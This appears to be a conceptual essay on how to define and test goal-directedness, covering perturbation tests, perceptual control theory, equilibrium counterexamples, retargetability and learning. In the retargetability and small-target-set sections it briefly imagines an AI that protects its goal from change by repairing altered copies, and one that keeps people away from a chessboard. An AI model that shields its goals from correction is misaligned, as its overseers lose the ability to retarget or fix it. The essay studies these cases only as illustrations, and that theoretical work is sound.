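One could keep the backup frozen throughout while testing the main thermostat, which would then score the full 2. One could also average over every order in which the parts might join the system, as the Shapley value in game theory does. This gives each thermostat 1, even though the backup never switched on. Whether that is fair depends on what the credit is for. The main thermostat did all the correcting on this occasion, but the room's ability to withstand the loss of a thermostat depends equally on the two, so no single score can measure both kinds of contribution.

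### The test for the controlled variable

Replaying a part's behaviour is easy in a simulation, but nobody can make a person reproduce exactly the movements they would have made without a disturbance. Psychologists who work on perceptual control theory have an older method that needs no replay. According to the theory, which William Powers developed, people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to a preferred state.

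Powers (1995) describes the test in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*. The experimenter picks a variable that the organism might be controlling, disturbs it, and predicts from physics how far it should move. If it moves less than a tenth as far as predicted, something must be opposing the disturbance. The experimenter then traces the opposition to the organism's actions and blocks the organism's view of the variable, for example with a blindfold. If the actions stop opposing the disturbance, the organism was controlling the variable. If they continue to oppose it, the experimenter has misidentified the controlled variable and must look for another explanation.

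Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, describes an experiment in which a person watches four short bars, or cursors, moving up and down on a screen. A separate random disturbance moves each cursor. The person also has a control stick that moves all four cursors at once, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked people to choose any one cursor and hold it still. To find out which one they had chosen, Powers calculated a stability factor for each:

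S = 1 − √(expected variance ÷ observed variance)

The expected variance is the variance the cursor would have if the stick's movements and the disturbance were unrelated. Suppose the disturbance has a variance of 1 and the stick cancels 80% of it at every moment. The stick's contribution has a variance of 0.64, so the expected variance is 1.64. Only a fifth of each disturbance gets through, so the observed variance is 0.04 and S is −5.4. Powers typically found values between −4 and −9 for the chosen cursor. For the other three cursors, S was close to zero in ten-minute runs but ranged from −1 to 1 in short ones. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard ended the control, while covering the others had no effect.

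Comp also follows from Powers's equations. The loop gain G is how far the response to a one-unit deviation moves the cursor, and it is negative if the response opposes the deviation. A disturbance that would move the cursor by one unit if the stick stayed still actually moves it by 1 ÷ (1 − G), which is Comp. Powers estimated a gain of −30 or stronger for most practised people, so Comp is at most 1/31 and Op is at least 3.4. A positive gain of 0.5 would double the effect of each disturbance.

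The two methods give conflicting results for the thermostat with the large temperature swing. Its Op was 10, but its S, with the swing as the disturbance, is about −0.01. Op in that example measures how completely the effect of one early change disappears, whereas S measures how well a part counters ongoing disturbances. S is more relevant for judging whether a part is holding a variable at a target.

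Powers's procedure also works better when there is a backup. The main thermostat's own heating opposes the disturbance, and it stops doing so when someone covers the thermostat's sensor, whether or not the backup then takes over. So the main thermostat passes the test. But passing shows only that a part is correcting the variable, not how much difference the part makes to the result.

Ordinary statistics can point to the wrong variable. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) describes a version with three cursors in which the stick's position has a correlation of about 0.1 with the cursor that the person is holding still, and 0.995 with the disturbance. The person sees the disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. Someone looking for the cause of the stick's movements would therefore choose the disturbance and dismiss the cursor as irrelevant, even though the person is moving the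 stick to keep that cursor still.

Watching closely doesn't help much either. In a demonstration Powers devised, two people each put a pen through one end of a pair of knotted rubber bands and move the pens on a whiteboard. One moves freely, and the other is told to keep the knot over a dot. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed 102 people a video of this and asked what the second person's instructions were. Nobody got it right, and a common answer was that the person was drawing a picture. In an online version, 26 of 203 newcomers got it right. In a further experiment, only five of the 40 people told to watch the knot worked out the answer, compared with four of the 39 told to watch the pen. The viewers could see the disturbances and the responses, but they were not comparing the knot's movement with how far it would have moved without the responses.

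The test depends on the experimenter thinking of the right variable. In the experiment with four cursors, people could also hold the difference between two cursors steady, or keep three of them in a straight line or at a fixed angle. Powers counted 16 such possibilities, and a person could control only one at a time with the stick.

Two candidates may also be so similar that most disturbances affect both. Someone who keeps a cursor level with a moving target might be controlling the vertical distance between the two or the angle of the line joining them. Richard Marken separated these by varying the horizontal gap, which changes the angle produced by a given vertical distance but not the distance itself. Two people tracked less accurately as the gap widened. A simulation that controlled the angle reproduced this decline. One that controlled the distance did so only when Marken also made its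 perception of distance worse at each wider gap, and even then the angle model matched the people's detailed movements better. With only two participants, one of them identified as R.M. and possibly Marken himself, the result is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a finding about people in general.

### Subtracting the default and damaging the parts

Alex Altair, of Dovetail, has proposed two other ways of assigning credit. Both build on Yudkowsky's measure, which scores a state by how unlikely it is to get a state at least that good. In *Draft introduction to optimization*, Altair calls this score absolute optimization and defines relative optimization as the change in it along a trajectory. With eight equally likely states, moving from the fourth best (1 bit) to the second best (2 bits) is a relative optimization of 1 bit.

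Some systems drift toward better states anyway, so Altair suggests running the system for the same time from many starting states and subtracting the mean relative optimization from that of the trajectory in question. Altair calls the difference counterfactual optimization.

This measure has a serious flaw as a way of crediting one part of a system. Suppose a system reaches the best of the eight states from every start, with an average gain of 1.9 bits. A run that starts at the fourth best state gains 2 bits, so its counterfactual score is only 0.1, and a run that starts at the best state gains nothing and scores −1.9. The scores over all the starts must average zero, however strongly the system steers, because the average gain already includes the effect of steering. The measure can pick out an unusual run, but to credit a thermostat we would need the average from rooms where the thermostat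 is missing or frozen. MacDermott's default distribution, which describes what to expect if nobody acts, is closer to what is needed.

Altair also proposes finding an optimizer by damaging the system one region at a time. The example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider gun is a pattern that keeps sending out small moving patterns called gliders. An experimenter could flip one cell, run the grid for 1,000 steps, count the gliders and repeat this for every cell. If flipping certain cells sharply reduces the count, Altair would locate the optimizer in those cells. In a large system, repeatedly halving the suspect region might find the optimizer faster.

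Some optimizers have no such location. If something destroyed all life in one square mile of the Earth's surface, life from elsewhere would eventually fill it again, so Altair describes evolution as a non-localized optimizer. A backup thermostat could produce the same result on a smaller scale. Damaging either thermostat alone would leave the room's temperature under control, so a search that tests one half of the house at a time would find neither if they were in different halves.

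Damaging parts of a system to locate its optimizer can also identify places where there is none. Altair notes that changing some blank cells could create a pattern that travels across the grid and destroys the gun, like an asteroid. The gun depends on the absence of such patterns, but that absence isn't part of the gun. Altair hopes that changing one cell at a time will avoid most such cases.

Searching for the optimizer by damaging parts of the system won't exclude necessary parts that do no steering. Cutting off the electricity stops a thermostat from correcting the temperature, as smashing its sensor does, and removing the liver in Filan's example stops the person from making money. The search would therefore count the power station and the liver as parts of the optimizer. Replaying each part's undisturbed behaviour instead of damaging it gives a better answer, because a power station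 that supplies the same voltage whatever the room's temperature scores zero.

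## Systems that converge without pursuing a target

Many physical systems, such as tea reaching room temperature, return to the same state after a disturbance, but few people would say that they aim at it. These systems are counterexamples to the claim that convergence implies targeting. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls the task of excluding them the equilibrium problem. His stock examples are a marble in a bowl and a pendulum that wind repeatedly disturbs.

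Daniel Filan gives the example of a bottle cap, which he credits to the AI researcher Abram Demski. The cap keeps the water from evaporating or spilling, so an experimenter can tip and shake the bottle a hundred times and find the water inside every time. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object of a suitable shape.

A commenter on Flint's essay passed on a larger example from Ramana Kumar, another AI researcher. If someone adds a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy, does the galaxy become a system that optimizes for having a really big black hole there? Matter that comes too close falls in by whatever route and doesn't come out. Once the hole settles down, its mass, spin and electric charge describe it completely, so most differences between the things that fell in no longer show. (Most stars are safer than the example suggests, because a star that keeps its distance can orbit for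 billions of years.)

The most general case is the drift of a closed system toward thermal equilibrium. Another commenter gave the example of a metal bar, which reaches a uniform temperature from any initial pattern of hot and cold that doesn't vaporize it. Principia Cybernetica Web treats this convergence of different causes on the same effect, maximum entropy, as the main innovation of thermodynamics.

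### How small is a small target set?

Flint's definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, a condition meant to exclude some of these cases. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint takes the bottle's basin and target set to be the same, namely all the arrangements with the water inside. Flint restates the point by saying that a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

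One reader objected that Flint had drawn the basin to suit the answer, since it seemed it could also include arrangements with water outside the bottle. The reader imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a special cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Eventually every water molecule in the room would hit the cap and end up inside. With Flint's narrow basin, this bottle fails to meet the definition, just as an ordinary one does, although it gathers water from the whole room.

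The objection is less damaging if the basin has to include every state from which the system reaches the target set, because an experimenter then can't choose the basin freely. A room full of vapour is in the basin for the special cap but not for the ordinary one, so Flint was right about the ordinary cap. But the special cap now passes, and it's hard to see why it would have a target if the ordinary cap has none. (A real one would need a power supply, because sorting molecules without one would violate the second law of thermodynamics.) Flint accepted a similar case in a reply to someone else, writing that a container built to evaporate water from anywhere inside it and condense it in one spot would be an optimizing system, much like a ball rolling downhill, and would have nothing resembling agency.

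Flint excludes the universe because nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy. The reader who raised the bottle objection thought this was backwards, since a system that gets almost everything in its basin into the target set sounds like a strong optimizer. Another commenter asked what "smaller" means, and whether a target set with one state fewer than the whole space would qualify.

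Whether a target is small depends on the measure, which is a rule for assigning sizes to sets of states. Suppose a box contains 10²⁰ gas molecules, and the target is for the share of them in the left half to be within a millionth of 0.5. If we measure states by that share, which can be anything from 0 to 1, the target covers two millionths of the range. If we instead count the ways of placing each molecule in the left or right half, the target contains practically every arrangement, because the share in a random arrangement typically differs from 0.5 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

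Flint counts microscopic arrangements for the universe, but measures the ball in the valley by its position. If we count microscopic arrangements for a marble too, the marble fails to qualify for the same reason as the universe. A 10-gram marble that comes to rest 5 centimetres lower turns about 0.005 joules of energy into heat. At room temperature, this multiplies the number of possible arrangements of the surrounding molecules by about 10 to the power of 5 × 10¹⁷. Nearly all the microscopic states of a sealed box containing the marble and its bowl therefore have the marble at the bottom.

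A commenter pointed out that this applies to every closed system, including a sealed chamber in which a mushroom grows from spores, because entropy always increases. Flint's builders would also fail the size condition. The condition therefore excludes everything when we count microscopic states, but admits thermal equilibrium again when we measure only the outcome variable.

The condition can also exclude a system with a real target. A commenter imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible, and which loses interest once anyone disturbs the pieces. The AI may work hard to keep people away from the board, but it never restores the position, so its basin is no larger than its target set. Redefining the target as "pieces in place and nobody nearby" would solve the problem, but only someone who already knew what the AI was doing would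 think to do so.

### More complicated mechanisms

Nagel's condition of orthogonality, which was supposed to exclude the marble, requires certain variables to be independent of one another. Bedau tries several readings of it. If at least two independent variables must govern a goal-directed system, the marble is excluded, but a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length varies with the local temperature. If two independent forces must pull the system back to its goal, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies when a magnet is placed under it.

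Nagel later required that the system's own organization produce the match between disturbance and response. For example, a steam engine's speed and the spread of its governor's arms vary independently once someone disconnects the governor from the engine. Bedau replies that the marble's return also depends on its system's organization, since it stops if someone shatters the bowl. Requiring an indirect causal connection doesn't help either. Bedau describes an absurd pendulum with a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it's no more goal-directed than a simple pendulum.

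Bedau concludes that the marble lacks a goal at least partly because its return to the bottom need not have value for anyone. If an animal had an organ of balance that worked like a marble in a bowl, or if people used one to check whether a surface was steady, the marble would be part of a goal-directed system, even though it would move exactly as before. If Bedau is right, disturbing the marble cannot settle whether it has a goal, and an experimenter would have to find out who benefits from its return.

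The value condition seems too strong. A thermostat in an abandoned house still corrects the temperature, and it would be odd to say that its target disappeared when the last occupant left. We could count the benefit that its designers intended, but then whether the thermostat has a target would depend on its history. The value condition also doesn't exclude the bottle cap, which is useful to whoever owns the bottle.

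### Distance from equilibrium

Heylighen counts an attractor as a goal only if it is far from equilibrium, meaning that the system needs a continuing flow of energy or matter to stay there. He sets this condition because a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl doesn't show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". A ball at rest, a capped bottle, a bar at uniform temperature and a settled black hole need no such flow.

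But a system sustained by a flow of energy or matter doesn't necessarily have a target. The vortex in a draining bathtub lasts only as long as water keeps arriving, and it usually forms again if a hand breaks it up. Bedau mentions the vortex to make a different point, that the water isn't good for the vortex because the vortex has no interests.

The one-kilowatt heater without a sensor imitates targeting even more closely. Suppose its room loses 50 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. When it's 0 °C outside, the room settles at 20 °C. If someone opens a window until the room cools to 16 °C and then closes it, the temperature climbs back to 20 °C, as it would with a thermostat. The difference appears only when the weather changes. At −5 °C outside, the room settles at 15 °C.

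*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* adds that the system must choose its direction, or appear to, unlike a leaf blown by the wind. But the perturbation test was supposed to help decide whether a system only appears to choose. *A Matter of Time* (2026) ties goal-directedness to an organization's tendency to maintain the conditions for its own survival, and contrasts this with goals that a designer assigns to a machine. That would explain why the heater has no goal, but a thermostat and a guided missile would have no goals of their own either. The paper also stresses that a system can return to these conditions after a perturbation without anticipating anything.

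Heylighen's restriction may also exclude too much. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) object in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* that it rules out the moving, self-maintaining patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation on a grid. These patterns meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness, but the simulation has no obvious energy variable. Pointing to the electricity used by the computer running Lenia wouldn't explain why Lenia would contain a goal and a simulation of a marble in a bowl would not, since running either simulation uses electricity.

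Cool and colleagues suggest grading systems by the structure of their attractors instead. Relevant features might include the number of free variables, which are directions in which a system can move without leaving its attractor, and how the system behaves near the edge of the basin. This would put the marble, a Lenia creature and a person on the same scale, with the marble presumably near the bottom. They leave open whether such a measure is possible. It would avoid a sharp boundary based on energy, but they have yet to show that a more complicated attractor means a clearer target. The Lorenz attractor, which comes from a model of air heated from below, is far more intricate than a thermostat's, but the air is not thought to be pursuing a target.

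### Getting round obstacles

A marble that hits a wall on its way down stays there, whereas Flint's robot lifts the marble over the wall. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* calls this ability to overcome or get around obstacles a hallmark of intelligent behaviour. A system may have to move away from its destination before it can reach it, which the paper compares to delayed gratification in psychology.

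The condition separates an ordinary bottle cap from a superintelligent one. A commenter on Filan's example imagined such a cap, with its own manufacturing arms, staying on its bottle even when people tried hard to remove it. Someone else asked how to count and weight the circumstances, since boulders outperform people at some tasks under realistic conditions. For example, a boulder will probably do better than a person at staying on a hillside through a storm. The number of obstacles a system can overcome therefore depends on a choice of measure, as the size of its target set did.

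Thermal equilibrium does surprisingly well on this test. If an insulating barrier divides a metal plate but leaves a gap at one end, heat still reaches the cold side through the gap, even where it must first flow away from that side. A gas released in a maze eventually fills every passage. Randomly shaking a tray can also move a marble out of a hollow and let it continue downhill. A black hole does worse because it does not slow a star in a wide, stable orbit, so the star stays in orbit.

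One could compare each detour with what random motion would produce. A dog that sees its water bowl behind a fence may go straight to the gate, while the gas spreads into every dead end as well as toward the exit. This comparison is useful, but the experimenter has to record the route as well as the outcome, so the evidence no longer comes from convergence alone.

A strict version of the condition would also imply that simple controllers have no targets. A lamp next to a thermostat's sensor can leave the rest of the room cold, and the thermostat cannot correct for this. Flint avoids this implication by treating robustness as a matter of degree. The thermostat then ranks above the marble and below the robot, but Flint doesn't specify how robust a system must be to have a target.

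### Changing the target

Retargetability looks more promising because it distinguishes the robot from the marble without counting obstacles. Flint suggests that perturbations that change a system's target but preserve its robustness may point to something like the concept of an agent. If changing a few bits makes the robot carry the marble uphill as reliably as it used to carry it downhill, the robot's behaviour depends on something that functions as a stored goal.

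An iron ball on a table can pass the same test. One commenter found it hard to imagine retargeting the meaning of "downhill" for flowing water, but then thought of iron balls rolling over hidden magnets. If three electromagnets sit under the table and a switch turns on one at a time, a light touch on the switch changes where the ball comes to rest, and the ball then returns to the new place after every push. The commenter was willing to call such a tunable process optimization. But the ball still only follows a force, as the marble does, and whoever operates the switch chooses the magnet.

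Whether a system can be retargeted also depends on where its boundary is drawn. A cup of tea can't be retargeted by itself, but if the system includes the room's thermostat, turning the dial changes the temperature the tea settles at. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues more generally that whether a physical system displays goal-directed behaviour depends on what one defines as the agent.

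Some systems with clear targets would fail the retargetability criterion. An AI could keep many copies of its goal and repair any copy that didn't match the rest, so that no microscopic change would redirect it. The criterion would then count the AI as less like an agent because it protected its goal more carefully. Retargetability is therefore good evidence that a system has a target, but a lack of it is little evidence that the system has none.

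### Learning to reach the target

Vanessa Kosoy's review of *The ground of optimization* proposes a stricter standard for agency, which she sums up as optimization plus learning. By this standard, an agent can steer any world in a class of possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy notes that the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is based on the same idea.

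Her reason is practical. If we think only about optimization, dangerous optimizers include infectious bacteria, runaway global warming, and an endlessly expanding bubble of a different kind of vacuum, which a particle accelerator might conceivably create. These risks have little in common with those from AI and need different solutions.

A thermostat illustrates what the condition adds. Its builder may have wired it backwards, so that it heats a warm room and cools a cold one. If an error in temperature shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per hour with correct wiring, it grows at the same rate with reversed wiring, and an error of 1 °C becomes 7.4 °C in four hours. A controller that could learn might measure the effect of its output for the first half hour, while the error grew to about 1.3 °C, and then reverse the output. After four hours the error would be about 0.2 °C. An experimenter can look for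 this kind of learning by changing the effects of a system's actions, instead of only changing its state.

Success in unfamiliar surroundings isn't enough to show that a system pursues a target, because tea reaches the temperature of any room that someone carries it into. The system must also use what has happened so far to change how it acts. If evolution counts as learning, even this requirement may not exclude pandemics, which Kosoy wants to exclude. Individual bacteria may learn little, but populations of them evolve resistance to drugs that their ancestors never encountered.

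No system can learn to succeed in every possible world either, because in some worlds the first wrong move does irreversible damage. Kosoy acknowledges this problem of "traps" but sets it aside. The experimenter therefore has to choose a class of worlds, much as the earlier conditions required choosing a measure or boundary.

The bigger problem with requiring learning is that many systems pursue a target without it. An ordinary thermostat does, and so does a chess program with a fixed strategy, which may beat every human opponent but would be useless if someone changed the rules. So learning can't be the condition missing from the claim that convergence implies targeting. These examples don't count against Kosoy's account of agency, since agency in that sense is narrower than having a target.

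### Accepting the counterexamples

The alternative is to count the marble as an optimizer, as Dovetail does, but take an interest only in agents. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* concedes that simple systems with attractors are poor examples of optimization, because people care about optimization when it is surprising or impressive.

Nagel had rejected this option because the concept would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and become superfluous. That is an exaggeration, since the positions of billiard balls and a satellite in an ideal orbit still fail the test. Bedau raises a better objection: the test would assign the wrong goal to a broken system. If a thermostat's sensor reads ten degrees too low, a room with the dial at 20 °C will reliably settle at 30 °C. By the convergence test, 30 °C is the target and the thermostat is working correctly.

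How much this matters depends on what the concept is for. An engineer repairing the thermostat needs to know that it was meant to produce 20 °C, while someone predicting the room's temperature needs to know that it actually produces 30 °C. Dovetail is concerned with dangerous AI, and for that purpose the state a system brings about matters more than the one its designer intended. Its position seems defensible for that purpose, but a further condition is needed to determine which optimizers are agents.

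The table compares the conditions discussed above. "Removed" means that a converging system would no longer count as having a target. The last column gives examples of what else would be lost.

| Condition | Marble in a bowl | Bottle cap | Black hole in a galaxy | Thermal equilibrium | Also lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small target set, measured by the outcome variable | Stays | Removed | Stays | Stays | AI guarding a chess position |
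| Small target set, counting microscopic states | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Every closed system, including the builders |
| Benefit to someone | Removed unless in use | Stays | Removed | Removed unless in use | Thermostat in an abandoned house |
| Far from equilibrium | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Lenia creatures |
| Gets round obstacles | Removed | Removed | Removed | Stays | Simple thermostats |
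| Retargetable by a tiny change | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Agents that protect their goals |
| Learns in unknown environments | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Thermostats and fixed chess programs |

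## Systems that pursue a target without converging

The marble and the black hole count against the claim that convergence implies targeting. The converse, that targeting implies convergence, also has counterexamples, and the most serious ones arise when a disturbance changes the goal.

### Goals with no single endpoint

Suppose a rocket pilot in empty space wants to travel as fast as possible and accelerates steadily. If a collision slows the rocket by 50 metres per second, it stays 50 metres per second slower than an undisturbed rocket for as long as both engines run (at speeds well below that of light). The gap can also grow, as it does when an investor who earns 5% a year and reinvests it all receives an unexpected gift of £100. After twenty years, she has £265 more than she would have had without the gift. Both people are clearly pursuing something, but there is no final speed or bank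 balance that they would reach both with and without the disturbance.

Physical limits can make such runs converge on an outcome that isn't the system's target. A car with its accelerator pressed to the floor settles at the speed where air resistance cancels the engine's push, perhaps 180 kilometres per hour. An experimenter might mistake that speed for the driver's target, although the driver wants to go faster. Fitting a stronger engine would expose the mistake, because the car would speed up, whereas a driver who wanted to do 180 would ease off.

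Other goals have many acceptable endpoints. Suppose someone wants twenty books on a shelf and doesn't care about their order. If a visitor scatters the books around the house, the owner will put all twenty back, but probably in a new order. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so an experimenter who repeats this will practically never record the same order twice, even though the count will be twenty every time. Flint's definition allows for this because a target set can have many members, but the experimenter has to know that the owner doesn't correct the order.

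An agent with a broad goal can also look as if it has a narrow one. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score an agent by how much assuming it has a certain goal improves predictions of its choices over random guessing. They tested the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to as many as four, the agent's score for its true goal fell, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to want only those. Blocking these squares would show whether it accepts the others.

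### Randomizing on purpose

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who shows heads 60% of the time will lose 60% of the rounds to an opponent who notices. Only an even chance of heads and tails leaves a clever opponent nothing to exploit, so a player who wants to win should make moves that are as scattered as possible. The winnings scatter too, and after 100 rounds for a pound each, a player will typically be about £10 up or down.

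Choosing uniformly at random is the best strategy in matching pennies, but the measure from MacDermott and colleagues gives any agent that does so a score of zero. That score makes sense in their main example, in which a mouse can turn toward a piece of cheese or away from it. A mouse that always turns toward the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that turns at random scores 0.

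Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that the measure treats an agent's success as independent of what other agents decide. In their example, two mice compete for the same cheese, and one sees the other move away from it. The mouse moving away may be bluffing, or it may be bad at following a scent, and the watching mouse's best move depends on which is true.

The proportion of heads does converge in matching pennies, and after 1,000 rounds it will nearly always be between 45% and 55%. The same is true of a fair coin that nobody is steering. An experimenter could distinguish the two by secretly giving the player a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A player who chose moves by tossing the coin and noticed the bias could toss twice for each move, count heads-then-tails as heads and tails-then-heads as tails, and ignore the other results. Both sequences have a probability of 0.21, so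 the moves would be even again. The player corrects a disturbance to the probability of heads, and the experimenter can detect that correction only over many rounds.

### Plans without feedback

A golfer about to putt from five metres will take aim again if someone moves the ball half a metre to the side. But if something deflects the ball by one degree just after the stroke, the ball misses, passing about 9 centimetres from the centre of a hole whose radius is about 5 centimetres. The golfer was aiming at the hole in both cases, but could correct only for the earlier disturbance.

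Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, give an equation that shows what feedback adds. Let r be the result a person wants, D the effect that a steady disturbance would have if nobody opposed it, and G the strength of the feedback. (They count corrective feedback as positive, whereas the equation from Powers's earlier paper counted it as negative.) If all quantities are in the same units, the result settles at

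result = r × G/(1 + G) + D × 1/(1 + G)

In a feedback system with a G of 30, roughly the strength that Powers found in practised people, about 3% of the disturbance gets through. A person who acts without seeing the result can't correct for the disturbance, so all of it gets through, and a well-calibrated plan produces r + D. When D is zero, this plan is more accurate than the feedback system, even though its results don't converge under disturbance. It produces exactly r, while the feedback system stops about 3% short.

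The golfer seems to have had a target and the rolling ball none. If so, the claim that targeting implies convergence applies only to disturbances that occur while the process can still respond. Scatter caused by later disturbances is not evidence that there was no target.

### Looking for something that isn't there

A system can't reach a goal object that doesn't exist, even if it searches for it. In 1963, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem against Braithwaite's account of goals, which relied on a system's ability to reach the same goal by different routes. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) discusses Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat never reaches a goal, so the account can't identify its goal from a success. Dropping the requirement of success doesn't help, because the crouching fits the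 goal of catching a bird as well as a mouse.

Okasha raises the same problem with a salmon that swims toward its natal stream after the stream has dried up. Rajcic and Søgaard take the cheese out of the mouse's maze. No route is then better than any other, so an observer can't tell a mouse looking for cheese from a mouse wandering at random.

The obvious repair is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. Tugby thinks this is probably the best option for defenders of Braithwaite and Nagel, but gives counterexamples. If the cat's owner offered it salmon just as the mouse came out, the cat would ignore the mouse it had been waiting for. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it wasn't waiting for cream. Another counterexample is a bird of prey that always wounds its victims without killing them, and so behaves as if wounding were its goal.

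Adding the condition that nothing gets in the way creates another problem, because nobody can list every possible obstacle. If "obstacle" just means anything that prevents success, the analysis amounts only to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Philosophers have had the same trouble defining dispositions such as fragility by what would happen if someone struck the object. Tugby therefore explores the idea that having a goal is a real property of a system, which explains what the system would do in other circumstances and isn't just a set of facts about what it would do.

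These objections matter more for defining a goal than for identifying one. An experimenter can release a mouse and keep the salmon in the fridge, and if the cat pounces, that is good evidence that it was waiting for a mouse. To test whether it was waiting for cream instead, the experimenter can seal the mousehole while the cat watches. A cat that was waiting for a mouse should eventually leave, while one that was waiting for cream has no reason to.

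The same approach works on a program that searches for a fraction whose square is exactly 2. It takes each denominator in turn and checks whether any numerator works, but none ever does because the square root of 2 isn't a fraction. Runs that start at denominators 1 and 1,000 stay 999 apart forever, so the program fails the perturbation test. Changing the 2 to 2.25, whose square root is a fraction, makes the runs converge. The first stops at 3/2 and the second at 1,500/1,000, which is the same number.

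### Changing the goal

In each case so far, the goal stayed the same throughout the experiment. A disturbance that changes the goal has a very different effect, as one can calculate for the simple thermostat that heats or cools a room in proportion to its distance from the set point. If the room starts at T₀ and the set point is s, its temperature after a time t is

T(t) = s + (T₀ − s)e^(−kt)

One can rearrange this to show how much each quantity contributes:

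T(t) = T₀ × e^(−kt) + s × (1 − e^(−kt))

If k is 0.5 per hour, then after ten hours kt is 5 and e^(−kt) is about 0.007. Raising the starting temperature by one degree raises the room's temperature by about 0.007 degrees, while raising the set point by one degree raises it by about 0.993 degrees. The two effects always add up to one degree, so the less the starting temperature matters, the more the set point must matter. The weights on r and D in Powers's equation add up to 1 in the same way.

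Suppose the room starts at 20 °C with the dial set to 20 °C. The table shows how several changes affect the room's temperature after the same ten hours.

| Change | Effect on the final temperature |
|---|---|
| Room starts 4 °C cooler | 0.03 °C lower |
| Room starts 4 °C cooler and the equipment works at half strength | 0.33 °C lower |
| Set point 4 °C lower | 3.97 °C lower |
| Sensor reads 4 °C too high | 3.97 °C lower |

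The fault in the thermostat's sensor has the same effect as turning the dial, because the thermostat responds only to the difference between the reading and the set point. A commenter on Flint's essay generalized from this that it is easier to retarget a system by interfering with its sensors than with the parts that carry out its actions. The thermostat corrects much of the effect of a weak heater, but it can't correct an error in the reading it relies on.

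An experimenter who disturbs everything at random could therefore fail to detect the thermostat's target. If only the starting temperature varies, with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the final temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.03 °C. Varying the set point by the same amount, independently of the starting temperature, raises this to 3.97 °C. The final temperatures are then almost as spread out as the starting ones, as they might be if the rooms had no target, even though every thermostat has brought its room close to its set point.

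A sensitive dial makes the effect larger. If turning the dial's edge by one millimetre changes the set point by 3 °C, an accidental one-millimetre turn changes the final temperature by 2.98 °C. In a digital thermostat that stores 20 as the binary number 10100, flipping the first digit changes the set point to 4. Flint's robot is even more sensitive, because flipping a single sign can redirect it.

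Whether this counts as amplification depends on the units. A figure of 99.3% is slightly less than 1, and the factor of 2.98 would become 29.8 if we measured the dial in centimetres. Comparing energy is fairer. Turning a dial takes a few thousandths of a joule, while warming the air in a 50-cubic-metre room by 5 °C takes about 300,000 joules from the mains. By that measure, the thermostat amplifies a change in its goal roughly a hundred million times.

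A retargetable optimizer converges on the same outcome when the world is perturbed, but it amplifies changes to its goal. A taxi driver finds a way round a closed street and still arrives at the right house, but a one-letter change in the address, from Mill Lane to Hill Lane, may send the taxi to the other side of the city. An agent that repairs damage to its own goal would be an exception.

MacDermott and colleagues note that one can't fully appreciate how goal-directed an instruction-following agent is without including the instruction among the variables it may care about. Suppose passengers ask a taxi to turn left or right equally often, and it always obeys. If their measure includes only where the taxi goes, the taxi scores 0, because no fixed preference for left or right predicts its turns better than chance. If the measure also includes the instruction, the taxi scores 0.69, the highest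 possible score for a choice between two options.

### Measuring how well the goal is met

The main reply to these counterexamples is that the experimenter should compare how well the system meets its goal, rather than the physical state it ends in. For the thermostat, the measure is the final gap between the room's temperature and the set point. Moving the dial by 4 °C creates a gap of 4 °C, which shrinks to 0.03 °C in ten hours, just as it would if the room had cooled by 4 °C, so both disturbances die away by this measure.

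The reply works better for some cases than for others.

| Case | Physical results | How well the goal is met |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot who wants to go ever faster | Differences in speed persist | Differences persist |
| Twenty books in any order | Orders scatter | Converges |
| Matching pennies | Moves scatter | Winnings scatter, but the chance of winning stays at one half |
| Putt disturbed after the stroke | Balls scatter | Scatters between hits and misses |
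| Cat at an empty mousehole | Vary with when the cat gives up | No mouse in any run |
| Thermostat with a changing set point | Follow the set point | Converges |

The test could be changed to let the pilot pass by measuring how far the rocket's speed falls short of the highest it could have reached since the disturbance. If the engine has been at full thrust throughout, the shortfall is zero in every run, even though the speeds differ. The putt remains a counterexample. The cat now passes, but for a bad reason, since a stone placed in front of the mousehole would catch exactly as many mice in every run.

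The reply requires the experimenter to know the goal before running a test that was supposed to reveal it. An experimenter can read a thermostat's goal from its dial, but an unfamiliar system may not have a dial. Without independent knowledge of the goal, the experimenter could declare all outcomes equally good, and every system would converge perfectly. The experimenter could also make up a goal to fit whatever happened, which is the problem that Yudkowsky's measure had with coin flips.

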